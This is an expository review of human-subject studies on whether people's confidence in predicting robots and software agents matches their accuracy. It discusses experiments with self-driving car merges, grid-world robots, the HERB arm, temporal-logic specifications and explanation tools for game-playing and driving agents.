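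The most natural explanation of the original pattern is that people overgeneralise from a brief look. They see the car go ahead and conclude that it always does. Going ahead is some evidence that a car is pushy, but in the worked example of the two merges, a single easy merge justified raising that estimate from 50% to only about 52%. People who do worse than those who saw nothing have raised it much further. Assuming that the car always goes ahead helps them on any test where it does, so a passenger who assumes this may not notice a problem until the traffic changes.

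### Did accuracy fall, or did confidence rise?

The score mixes accuracy with confidence, so we can't tell from it whether these people gave more wrong answers, were surer of the wrong answers they gave, or both. More wrong answers would mean they have a worse mental model of the car. If they were only surer, their model is no worse, but their confidence is badly misplaced.

Huang and colleagues recorded each answer and each rating, so their data could settle this, but in the 2017 paper they analysed only the combined score. Huang's doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), has a chapter that draws on the conference paper and its 2019 journal version. The dissertation also uses only that score to compare the participant groups' performance. In the journal version, Huang and colleagues concluded that their models did not fully capture how people extrapolate from what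 they have seen, and they proposed a stronger model.

The dissertation describes the stronger model and compares it with the confidence ratings. Participants had rated all four paths in each situation, and Huang checked how well different theories of learning predicted the average ratings. If people reason only about the car's objective, their ratings should follow the five forgiving models, whose predictions had correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 with the ratings. If people instead compare each path with what they saw the car do in similar situations, they should give high ratings to paths that resemble ones they remember. That theory did about as well, with a correlation of 0.40. A hybrid theory, in which people consider a path likely only if both kinds of reasoning support it, had correlations of 0.40 to 0.61.

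So people's confidence in a path seems to depend partly on whether they have seen the car do something similar. A passenger who has never seen the car drop behind another vehicle would then rate that path as unlikely even where the car's objective clearly calls for it. This makes the misplaced-confidence explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out a fall in accuracy, and even the best hybrid leaves more than 60% of the variation in average ratings unexplained.

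In Huang's simulations, the program's demonstrations taught simulated viewers much less when those viewers ignored one of the car's features. When they ignored acceleration, the ranking of the teaching methods looked similar to the one from real participants. Huang suggests that people watching a video may have overlooked how sharply the car sped up or braked. A passenger would feel this, so people might learn more from riding in the car than from watching a video.

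### Lower confidence on harder predictions

A person with only a rough idea of a robot's objective could still have useful confidence if they were less sure in situations where a rough idea isn't enough. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) tested something close to this in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated in advance how hard a prediction would be by counting how many of the objectives a person might believe the robot has would lead to the right answer.

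Imagine a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. A viewer knows that the robot loses points for crossing mud, but not how many. For simplicity, assume the viewer considers any penalty from 0 to 10 points equally likely. The robot then reaches a patch of mud that it can cross or go around.

| Extra steps to walk around | What the robot does | Mud costs that give the right answer | Overlap |
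|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | walks around | above 2 | 80% |
| 4 | crosses | below 4 | 40% |
| 8 | crosses | below 8 | 80% |

The middle prediction is hard because most of the objectives that the viewer finds plausible would send the robot around the mud. A viewer who is roughly right about the objective will therefore usually predict the wrong path. The viewer can get the other two predictions right even when far off about the objective.

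Lee and colleagues did the same with three features at once:

1. They describe what the viewer might believe as a set of possible weights. They scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, since doubling them all would change nothing about the robot's behaviour. With three features, the possible weights then form the surface of a sphere, and what the viewer already knows narrows this down to a part of the surface.
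2. They take the path that the robot would follow in the test and compare it with alternatives. Each alternative rules out the weights under which it would have scored higher than the robot's path. The weights that survive every comparison are the ones that yield the right behaviour.
3. They measure how much of the viewer's set survives. The difficulty of the test is 1 divided by this overlap.

The standard method in inverse reinforcement learning generates the alternatives for the second step by changing one action at a time. This produces some odd paths, such as one where the robot avoids one patch of mud and then walks through the next. People are more likely to imagine a robot that consistently avoids mud, so Lee and colleagues added the paths that the robot would take under objectives sampled from the viewer's possible beliefs.

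An earlier version of their measure used only the size of the set of weights that yield the right behaviour, so it missed cases where many objectives would produce the path but people have hardly any of them in mind. The new measure accounts for this, but it doesn't measure what each participant believes. Lee and colleagues assumed that, after the demonstrations, every participant knew only whether each feature was good or bad. The measure therefore rates how hard a test should be for a typical viewer, and an attentive viewer might find the same test easy.

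Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people on Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and removed 4 who performed far worse than the rest. Each person saw robots in three grid worlds. One was the delivery world, which also had a battery to recharge. In another, the robot received different penalties for crossing two kinds of tile. In the third, the penalty for moving fell once the robot picked up a skateboard or followed a certain path. Abstract shapes and colours stood in for the mud and the skateboard, so participants couldn't rely on knowing that mud is unpleasant. Participants were told which features mattered and had to work out the weights from five or seven demonstrations, which they could rewatch as often as they liked.

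After each set of demonstrations, participants predicted the robot's path in six new situations, two at each of three levels of difficulty. They had to produce the path themselves, and the path counted as correct only if it was optimal. They also rated their confidence in each answer on a 5-point scale.

Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, so the overlap measure predicts difficulty well. Confidence fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.36.

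That figure doesn't show that people knew when they were wrong, because Lee and colleagues compared confidence with difficulty, not with correctness. Suppose a participant is 95% sure on the easy tests, 90% on the medium ones and 85% on the hard ones. Their confidence falls as difficulty rises, but with 40% accuracy on the hard tests, they are overconfident there by 45 percentage points. The correlation would look much the same whether participants were like this or well calibrated. Confidence was also rated on a 5-point scale, which has no agreed conversion to a percentage that could be compared with the 40%.

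The correlation is more informative about discrimination, meaning how well people's ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones. If people always rated easier tests higher but otherwise couldn't tell which of their answers were right, the area under their ROC curve would be about 0.73, given the accuracy at each level, where 0.5 is chance. Noticing that a test is hard would therefore help people discriminate even without any other insight. But participants' ratings followed difficulty much more loosely, and the correlation doesn't show whether they had any other sense of which answers were wrong. The analysis also pooled three observations from each of 212 people. If some people rate everything 4 and others rate everything 2, the pooled correlation is weaker, so individuals may have adjusted to difficulty more than −0.36 suggests.

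Lee and colleagues have made their data and analysis code public, so researchers could compare each confidence rating with the correctness of the answer without running a new experiment.

That comparison would be especially interesting because half of the participants had watched demonstrations designed to surprise them. A program estimated what a viewer would expect after the demonstrations so far, then chose one that contradicted that expectation. These participants did better than the others on hard tests (44% against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%), and they reported more mental effort. If the surprises also made them less confident, their confidence may have matched their accuracy better on the hard tests and worse on the easy ones. The paper compares the two groups' accuracy and effort but not their confidence.

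### Surer after a more confusing demonstration

In a 2017 experiment, confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, Li, Scalise and colleagues showed 90 people on Mechanical Turk a series of maps of a park divided into tiles of grass and rock. Each map had a single path that a robot had taken from left to right. Participants indicated how much the robot seemed to like each terrain and drew the path they expected it to take across a new map. They then rated their confidence in this prediction from 1 to 5.

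On six of the maps, the robot preferred one terrain. Each tile of that terrain added 1 penalty point to its path, and each tile of the other added 10. Li and colleagues varied how often the path changed direction, which usually meant that the robot was avoiding something, and how many compromises it included. A compromise was a tile the robot disliked but crossed because every way around would have had a higher total penalty. They scored accuracy as the penalty of the best path divided by the penalty of the path the participant drew, so a score of 0.5 means that the drawn path had twice the lowest possible penalty.

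| Changes of direction | Compromises | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.51 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.62 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 3.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 3.57 |

Seeing the robot change direction made people both more accurate and more confident. When the path included four compromises, accuracy fell for every number of turns, but confidence rose. Both effects were statistically significant. People were equally accurate (0.62) on two of the maps, but their average confidence was 2.81 on one and 3.56 on the other, a difference that spans almost the full range in the table.

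Li and colleagues had predicted that compromises would lower confidence, and they offer only a tentative explanation for the result. People who have never seen the robot cross rock may be unsure what it would do if it had to. Seeing it cross some gives them evidence, but that evidence is easy to misread. A robot that crosses four tiles of rock seems not to mind rock much, unless the viewer works out how much rock it would have met on every other route.

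This fits well with the ratings in Huang's dissertation. In both cases, people seem to become confident because they have seen the robot do something similar, whether or not what they saw reveals much about its objective.

The pattern didn't hold everywhere. On ten other maps, the robot had no preference between the terrains. After a path with no turns that crossed equal amounts of grass and rock, average accuracy was 0.99 and confidence was 4.24. After one that crossed four times as much of one terrain as of the other, which looks like a preference, accuracy was 0.95 and confidence was 3.50. Here the misleading path lowered both. (Accuracy is high on these maps because a robot with no preference just takes a shortest path, and most people draw something close to one.)

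The rise in confidence after compromises is also small, between a quarter and a third of a point on the 5-point scale. It comes from comparing a few individual maps, which everyone saw in the same order, so a peculiarity of one map could account for part of it. Li and colleagues compared average confidence with average accuracy across maps, but didn't report whether the people who were most confident about a given map had drawn better paths on it. Still, a viewer's confidence can evidently go up after a demonstration that makes their predictions worse.

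### More time with the robot

*Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested how much people learn from repeatedly watching a robot move. HERB, a two-armed robot, reached for a bottle on a table. Its objective was to keep its arm movement short and avoid obstacles. Twenty-five people watched 13 videos of it reaching for bottles in different places. Before and after watching, they took a test with six situations. In each, they imagined the reach, watched three possible versions, and chose the one they had expected, or none. They were not told which answers were right.

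Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. It reached 84% on situations that had also appeared in the videos, but did not improve for two bottle positions that Dragan and Srinivasa had left out.

After watching the videos, participants rated their confidence that they could predict HERB's movements at 5.76 out of 7 on average, and their improvement at predicting it in new situations at 5.6. The improvement rating was too high for the two bottle positions they hadn't seen. People did better when the bottle was in a familiar place and only the arm's starting position or an obstacle was new, so the rating was more accurate for those situations. The confidence rating is harder to judge because Dragan and Srinivasa asked for it once, about HERB in general. It measures how well people felt they understood the robot and can't be checked against any particular answer.

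The paper also reports a correlation of 0.73 between accuracy and ratings of how predictable HERB's movement was. This doesn't show that confidence matched correctness, because the two measures agree largely as a result of measuring nearly the same thing. Participants rated how well each of the three movements matched what they had expected, and the analysis used their rating of the movement that HERB would really make. Someone who had just picked that movement as the one they expected would naturally say that it matched their expectations.

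Dragan and Srinivasa then changed the robot's objective so that it penalized moving the wrist more than moving the shoulder, the reverse of how people reach for things. In a new group of people, accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%. When the test included the more natural movement as an option, people chose it slightly more often than the right one (48% against 43%), even after watching 13 videos of the robot moving differently. They apparently already had firm ideas about how an arm moves, which the videos only partly changed.

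Dragan and Srinivasa showed other groups 21 or 29 videos. Final accuracy was no higher with 21 videos than with fewer, and it was lower with 29, though they caution that the drop may be due to chance or to something confusing about the added videos. Together with the near-zero correlation in Huang and colleagues' experiment, this makes it doubtful that more of the same exposure will correct a wrong mental model.

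*Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023), a workshop paper that applies a theory of classroom learning to robots, describes the HERB videos as partly a form of repetition. In that theory, learners first need repetition and then contrast, which means seeing an example of the behaviour next to a counter-example while other things stay the same. Huang and colleagues' participants saw some contrast, because they watched the car merge both ahead and behind. A fuller contrast would put two cars with different objectives in the same traffic, so that viewers could see where a pushy car and a cautious one behave differently. Viewers might also see in how many situations the two behave alike, which could make them less sure of a conclusion they had drawn from an easy merge.

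These experiments don't show how confidence changes as people see more of a robot. Psychologists have reported that when people are getting to know each other, their confidence grows faster than their accuracy. To find out whether this also happens with robots, researchers would have to ask the same people for predictions and confidence ratings after, say, two, five and ten demonstrations. Huang and colleagues asked only at the end. Lee and colleagues asked after all the demonstrations in each world. Li and colleagues asked after every map, but the robot's preferences changed between maps.

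Dragan and Srinivasa came closest to testing whether confidence matches understanding, using a measure that didn't involve a rating scale. They asked 16 people to stand as close to the real robot, HERB, as they could while still feeling confident that its arm wouldn't hit them when it reached for a bottle. Where a person stood was a kind of prediction about the arm's path, and it could be right or wrong. At first people stood about 33 inches away on average. After watching videos of HERB reaching, they moved more than 7 inches closer, although their ratings of how comfortable they would be working next to it were already high, at 6.5 out of 7, and hardly changed. On average they chose almost exactly the right distance, but 8 of the 16 stood too close.

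## Experiments in which people read a robot's rules or rewards

A passenger who knows exactly how a self-driving car weighs saving time against keeping its distance from other cars doesn't have to infer this from its driving, but can still wrongly predict what the car will do at the next merge.

Some engineers describe a robot's behaviour with formal specifications, which are rules in a logical language where every symbol has an exact meaning. Researchers often say that this makes the robot "interpretable" to people. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence of this in papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic, a family of languages for stating when things must happen. They found 25 papers that claimed interpretability, of which three cited social science in support and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

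### Does the robot always win?

Siu and colleagues then tested the claim with 62 adults. They recruited from an MIT volunteer pool that includes the general public, and emailed formal methods research groups to find experts.

The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home without running into red players, who never move. Each question showed a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's plan. MIT News (2023) put the task in plain words: "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Participants chose one of three answers:

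- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- The rules are invalid, because a plan can obey them and still lose.

The rules came in three formats: a raw formula in signal temporal logic (the STL of the title), an indented English translation, or a decision tree. After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They rated their confidence in each answer on a 5-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, and the best scorer earned another $25. The confidence ratings didn't affect their pay.

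### One judgement, step by step

A much simpler invented case shows what makes these judgements hard. A robot is in a corridor of five squares. It starts at home on square 1, and at each step it can move one square or stay where it is. The flag is on square 4, a red player stands on square 5, and the game lasts 10 steps. The robot has three rules:

1. At every step, it is on a square below 5.
2. At some point from step 1 to step 10, it is on square 4.
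3. At some point from step 1 to step 10, it is on square 1.

In signal temporal logic, the same rules are

G[0,10](x < 5) ∧ F[1,10](x = 4) ∧ F[1,10](x = 1)

where x is the robot's square, G means "at every step in this period", F means "at some step in this period" and ∧ means "and".

The right answer is that the rules are invalid, because a robot can obey all three and still lose. Nothing in them requires the robot to come home after reaching the flag. A robot that waits on square 1 for one step, then walks to the flag and stays there, obeys the rules and loses. This is easy to miss because the rules read like a summary of how to win, which is to avoid the red player, get the flag and come home. It's also easy to find a plan that works, such as walking to the flag by step 3 and returning home by step 6.

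Making the third rule apply only from step 8 onwards fixes the problem. The flag is three steps from home, so a robot that is at home at step 8 or later can't reach the flag afterwards and must have reached it already. Step 7 is a more obvious starting point, but the rules would still fail because the robot could stay at home until then and reach the flag at step 10. Another repair is to end the period for reaching the flag before the period for being at home begins, as in the second row of the table.

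| When it must be on the flag's square | When it must be at home | Walking to the flag and straight back | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 10 | Steps 1 to 10 | obeys the rules and wins | invalid: a plan can lose |
| Steps 1 to 5 | Steps 6 to 10 | obeys the rules and wins | valid |
| Steps 1 to 2 | Steps 6 to 10 | breaks the rules | invalid: no plan can obey |

A single winning plan shows that the robot can win, but to show that it must win, a person has to rule out every losing plan. With three choices at each of 10 steps, this corridor allows up to 59,049 sequences of moves, too many for a person to check one by one. The real questions used a two-dimensional grid and rules with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News that these rules were no longer than a paragraph of text and much shorter than those of any real system.

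### Poor accuracy, and confidence that hardly tracked it

Participants answered an average of 13.6 of 30 questions correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, above the participants' average. Scores varied more than luck alone would explain, since equally able participants would have had a standard deviation of only about 9 points.

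The format made no significant difference to accuracy, even though participants tended to prefer the English translation and several commented that the symbols were a hindrance. In English, a person still has to think of the case where the robot goes home too early. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder, though there was a slight trend in that direction.

Siu and colleagues compared confidence directly with correctness, which most of the experiments in which people watch a robot did not do. They averaged each participant's confidence ratings separately for right and wrong answers. Confidence was higher for right answers, and chance would rarely produce such a consistent gap (p = 0.005). But the gap was tiny, with an effect size (d) of 0.09, or about a tenth of the typical variation in average confidence from person to person. Researchers conventionally call a d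 of 0.2 small.

We can roughly convert this d of 0.09 into an area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The area would be about 0.53 if a participant's ratings varied from question to question about as much as average ratings varied between people, and about 0.58 if they varied only a third as much. A supervisor who checked the answers a participant was least sure of would catch hardly more mistakes than one who checked answers at random.

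Even this small gap may not mean that people could tell which of their answers were wrong. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people to judge whether arguments were valid and found they were more confident on valid problems than invalid ones. Siu and colleagues' participants did much better on valid rules. If they also felt surer about valid rules, their confidence would be higher for right answers even if they couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

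### How one winning plan can mislead

Participants were right significantly more often than wrong when the rules were valid (d = 0.82), but wrong significantly more often than right when a plan could obey the rules and still lose (d = −1.12). Both effects are large. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to judge the rules valid an affirmation bias. It is more dangerous than the opposite bias because people usually check a robot's rules to find out how it could fail.

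They suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. The corridor example shows how this could produce both the errors and the confidence. Walking to the flag and straight back wins under both the first and second sets of rules in the table. A person who stops there answers "valid" both times, which is wrong for the first set and right for the second. They did the same work and found a winning plan both times, so they have no reason to feel less sure when they are wrong. Finding that plan does justify confidence that the robot can win, but they were asked a different question.

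This can't be the whole explanation. Someone who searched for one winning plan and never made a mistake would get all the valid rules right and score at least about 50%. The average was 45%, so people also made other errors, such as misreading a rule or missing a plan. Siu and colleagues didn't observe how participants searched, so the explanation is a conjecture.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers who already knew a related language, linear temporal logic. In one task, participants judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They were right more often than people in the capture-the-flag study, but they too had more trouble when the correct answer was no. In one of the three rounds that Siu and colleagues could compare, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong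 ones on sequences that broke the formula. This difficulty can't come from stopping at the first winning plan, because participants had only one sequence to check. People may be readier to say yes than no. Siu and colleagues point to psychological research in which people take longer to process negative cases and prefer to avoid the effort.

The bias may also depend on the details of the task. In a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also called *STL*, a rule's validity no longer predicted whether people judged it correctly. However, when people answered wrongly about invalid rules, their plans did tend to obey the rules, as we would expect from the one-winning-plan explanation.

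### Were the experts overconfident?

Thirteen of the 62 participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or more out of 5. Siu and colleagues had lowered some people's ratings after reading their explanations, because a few thought everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic. The 13 were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants with greater familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. Siu and colleagues conclude that participants tended to be overconfident, particularly those familiar with formal methods.

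Because the scale was verbal, we can judge overconfidence only roughly from the ratings, and only when they are near the top of the scale. The experts' ratings were, and MIT News reports that they did only slightly better than novices in a study where the average was 45%. It's fair to call the experts overconfident, but we can't say by how much. The other 49 participants were less confident, so even a rough judgement about them is unreliable. The hard-easy effect could also make people look overconfident on questions as hard as these.

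There is only limited evidence that experts were equally confident whether right or wrong. The less familiar participants showed a small but consistent gap in confidence between right and wrong answers (d = 0.12, p = 0.002). A comparison with only 13 people would detect an equally consistent gap among the experts about one time in three. The experts' ratings were also near the top of the 5-point scale, which left little room for a gap. The experts may have had no sense of which answers were wrong, or the same faint sense as the other participants.

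These experts were also new to the task. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that people in formal methods usually work with specifications at a higher level and rarely practice checking them by hand. Engineers can leave that to a program called a model checker, which proves whether a system can reach a given outcome. The experts knew the notation well, which may have made them confident that they could also check specifications by hand.

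Still, experts make mistakes with notation they know well. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot gave reasoning problems to 120 people who knew Z, a language for specifying software. In the experiment on "if" statements, participants were right 98% of the time on the simplest inference (if p then q; p; therefore q), but only 73% of the time when p was false and nothing followed. Accuracy rose with expertise. Vinter and colleagues warn that because people tended to make the same errors, a reviewer may well miss them. These results are about accuracy, but they suggest one way a whole team could become confident in a wrong answer, with each member taking the others' agreement as confirmation.

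Participants in the capture-the-flag study knew that the robot was supposed to win, and they had its rules in front of them. Their mistakes were about what the rules allow, so the study doesn't show that people who infer a hidden objective from a robot's driving would be equally unable to tell when they are wrong. It does show that people can have this trouble even when the rules are written down. The study's most solid finding is that confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This finding depends very little on what "very confident" means, and it rests on 62 people's judgements of 60 different cases, a much broader test than the six traffic situations in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

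### Predicting a robot from its goals or rewards

People do far better when they choose the behaviour that fits from a few options. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), a preliminary study in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, compared two ways of stating what a robot should achieve. A goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end, such as where a suitcase should be. A reward function was a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

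Fifteen people took the prediction test, and most had never taken an AI course. They saw three simulated tasks: a robot that moved a suitcase around a workspace, a robot that stacked blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. For each task, they saw a goal and a reward function, each with three videos, and picked the video that best fitted each one.

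Participants predicted correctly 93% of the time from goals (42 of 45 answers) and 91% from rewards (41 of 45), a difference of one answer. Yet most said that goals were easier to predict from (87%) and more intuitive (80%).

The contrast with the 45% in the capture-the-flag study has a lot to do with the question people were asked. Someone shown three videos can check each against the rewards and discard the ones that don't fit, without having to think of a behaviour they haven't seen. The tasks were also simple, with six or seven facts and four or five actions each. A passenger wondering whether a car will go ahead or behind at the next merge is a bit like Rani and colleagues' participants, but an engineer who has to approve the car's rules for every road has a harder job.

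Rani and colleagues didn't ask how confident people were in each prediction, so their prediction test measured only accuracy. Confidence ratings wouldn't have been very informative anyway, because only seven of the 90 answers were wrong. Their closest measure of confidence was a standard workload questionnaire, on which people rated their own performance from 0 to 20. They don't say which end of the scale meant good performance, but it was presumably the top, since people who were nearly always right and reported little effort gave themselves about 17.

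The same ratings tell us more in a second test. In it, 15 other people watched a video of a robot and had to write a goal and a reward function that would produce the same behaviour.

| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour: share right | 93% | 91% |
| Predicting behaviour: self-rated performance (0 to 20) | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Writing the objective: share right | 18% | 47% |
| Writing the objective: self-rated performance (0 to 20) | 14.2 | 10.2 |

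People who wrote objectives rated themselves significantly higher with goals than with rewards, although they were right only 18% of the time with goals and about half the time with rewards. The marking was a little stricter for goals, because a goal had to match a list of correct facts, while a reward function only had to produce the right behaviour. Even so, a self-rating of 14 out of 20 with goals was too high for that level of accuracy.

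Their most common mistake with goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. For example, they wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, even though the video ended with the suitcase on the floor. They seem to have described the steps of the task, which feels like a good way to tell a robot what to do, and so produced a goal that the robot could never reach.

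Rani and colleagues then added animations to the videos to show when each fact stopped being true. Five new participants got 73% of the goals right, compared with 18% for the earlier participants, but rated their own performance with goals lower, at 11.7. With only five people, the lower rating could easily be due to chance.

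## Studies of people investigating an agent through explanations

After finding one winning plan for a robot, a person has to look for a losing one, and few people do. Some tools for studying software agents make that kind of search easier. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes one that lets people request video clips of an agent in situations they choose.

In their studies, the agent drives a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The user fills in drop-down menus that say how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, a user can ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The program turns the request into a temporal logic formula, which the user never has to read, and searches recorded driving for clips that satisfy it. It then plays up to four, chosen at random, and offers more if there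 are any.

In a first study, 38 people with no training in logic learned to match requests with clips and descriptions, and about 90% of them were right on four of the six questions. A second study tested whether the tool, ASQ-IT, helps people work out what is wrong with an agent. The 13 participants were all graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched a fixed series of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks moments when the agent's choice matters a lot.

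The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Participants had to find this trigger, and they worked through three tasks:

1. They practised on a different faulty agent, choosing its trigger from a list of four.
2. They watched two clips of the colliding agent and suggested what might set it off.
3. They used ASQ-IT or the fixed clips to test their suggestions, then gave a single final answer.

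After each task, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Amitai sat with each participant for about 45 minutes and encouraged them to think aloud as they worked. Their comments showed why their confidence changed, which ratings alone can't show.

### How a request can correct confidence or inflate it

One participant suspected that the trigger was being above another car, either in lane 2 or in any lane, and rated their confidence at 5. The table shows what clips would look like under these two hypotheses and a third that the participant thought of later. (It assumes that nothing set off the fault before the clip began.)

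| Clips requested | Trigger is lane 2 and above a car | Trigger is above a car, any lane | Trigger is lane 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2, above a car | collides | collides | collides |
| Lane 3, above a car | drives normally | collides | drives normally |
| Lane 2, not above a car | drives normally | drives normally | collides |

The participant started with the first row. The car seemed to lose control, and they became more confident, although this result fits all three hypotheses. They then asked for clips with the car above another in any lane. Most of the clips were from lane 2, so they specified other lanes, and they also tested lane 2 alone. They ended with the right answer and a confidence of 6.

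The same tool could mislead a less careful user who believes that being above a car is enough. They might ask for clips of that, get mostly clips from lane 2, see the car lose control in most of them, and become surer of an answer that is only partly right. Amitai and colleagues don't describe this exact case, but they report a participant who grew more confident in a partial answer through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

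### What thirteen people can show

Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their confidence in a way the researchers judged justified. Two became more confident after finding the trigger. Four became less confident because they had to revise their ideas or realised they hadn't found the exact answer. Of the other two, one had found and checked the right trigger and reported no change, which also seems reasonable. The other was the participant with confirmation bias.

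Four of the five people with fixed clips also adjusted their confidence sensibly. Three of them lowered it because they couldn't find clips that would test their ideas. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence."

Amitai and colleagues say these participants "calibrated" their confidence, by which they mean that it moved in a sensible direction. Someone who is wrong and drops from 7 to 6 has made a justified change but is still far too confident. The researchers also knew the right answer when they judged the changes, and Amitai's presence may have made people more cautious.

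The numbers are too small to show that ASQ-IT improves people's confidence. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users (75%) made justified changes. If everyone's confidence had gone up or down at random, with half of the changes counting as justified, a result at least this high would occur about one time in seven. The true share among such users could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. ASQ-IT users also did no better than people with fixed clips, of whom four out of five (80%) made justified changes.

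Their answers differed more. Four of the five people with fixed clips named the exact trigger among their suggestions before testing them, but only one gave it as a final answer. Three rejected it in favour of something broader. Among ASQ-IT users, the number giving the exact trigger rose from two of eight to four. If the tool made no difference, chance would still produce final results at least this favourable to it about one time in three. But the people with fixed clips show that a fall in confidence can be appropriate for someone's final answer even when they would have done better to keep an earlier idea.

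### Satisfied users and accurate users

A counterfactual image can also help explain an agent by showing a slightly altered situation in which the agent would act differently. If Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, but does take it in a picture with the ghost removed, the agent is probably avoiding the ghost.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman with different objectives. One earned the game's usual points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for each step it survived. Participants saw five situations for each agent and picked up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point if they picked the right object and no wrong ones. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction with the explanations.

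| Explanation | People | Agents understood, out of 3 | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations and actions only | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| With images from an older method | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| With GANterfactual-RL images | 23 | 1.65 | similar to the older method |

The new images helped people understand the agents but didn't make them more satisfied. Huber and colleagues tested only whether satisfaction was higher with the new images than without any, and got a p-value of 0.996. In a one-sided test, a value so close to 1 means satisfaction was clearly lower. Some participants complained about visual glitches in the images.

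The gain in understanding may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactual images, which could only remove people from the groups that had them. They excluded seven of the 30 people with the new images and nobody from the group without images, so the comparison may partly reflect how careful the remaining participants were. The images also weren't very reliable. In a separate check, the Pacman agents took the intended action in only 46% to 59% of the new images and 20% to 28% of the older ones, and participants had no way of knowing which images were wrong.

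Understanding the agents also didn't help people choose between them. Participants had to say which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer, and neither kind of image made a significant difference. This may be because people expect an agent that survives longer to score more. The agent rewarded for survival lasted about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the one that favored blue ghosts lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036.

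In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) tried to improve on these images by showing only situations the agent could reach in a few moves. Their participants studied two agents that had to shoot a dragon on a small grid. One took long detours to avoid the penalty for chopping down walls, and the other took the quickest route. Participants predicted each agent's next action in new situations, then said which agent they would use to keep penalties low and which to finish quickly.

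| | GANterfactual-RL images (58 people) | RACCER images (63 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Next action predicted correctly | 70.9% | 76.2% |
| Right agent chosen for a preference | 58.6% | 53.2% |

The difference in predictions was statistically significant, but the difference in choices was not. Neither group was clearly better than chance at choosing between the two agents, the question most closely related to the agents' priorities. Participants nevertheless rated the RACCER images significantly more useful for understanding the agent, more detailed and more complete, though not more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. People can evidently learn to predict many of an agent's moves, and find the explanation useful, without working out its priorities.

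Neither study had people report how sure they were of each answer. Someone can be dissatisfied with a blurry image but certain of what it shows, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the images made people overconfident.

### Confidence when choosing between agents

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They asked 74 people to judge which of two agents was better and to say how confident they were in each choice. Some participants watched separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent. The others watched clips from a program called DISAGREEMENTS, which finds moments when the two agents would act differently and shows what each does next on the same screen.

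People who saw the disagreements chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs of agents. The separate clips misled some of the others. In one, the best agent's frog leapt between logs in a way that looked indecisive, and participants seem to have judged the agent less favorably because of it. But the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence, rated from 0 to 6 for each choice. If the groups were really about equally confident, their confidence can't have matched their accuracy in both cases, because one group was right much more often.

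In a second experiment, more directly about objectives, 45 people watched clips of simulated cars with different reward functions and judged which traits were dominant in each car. One car's objective was to keep its distance from other vehicles, but it happened to be in the bottom lane in all of its HIGHLIGHTS clips. People who saw these clips did badly at comparing it with a car rewarded for driving in that lane, because the clips fitted both objectives. DISAGREEMENTS clips had a similar problem with another pair, where a car that was supposed to keep its distance had an empty lane ahead and could drive fast. Again, confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of clips.

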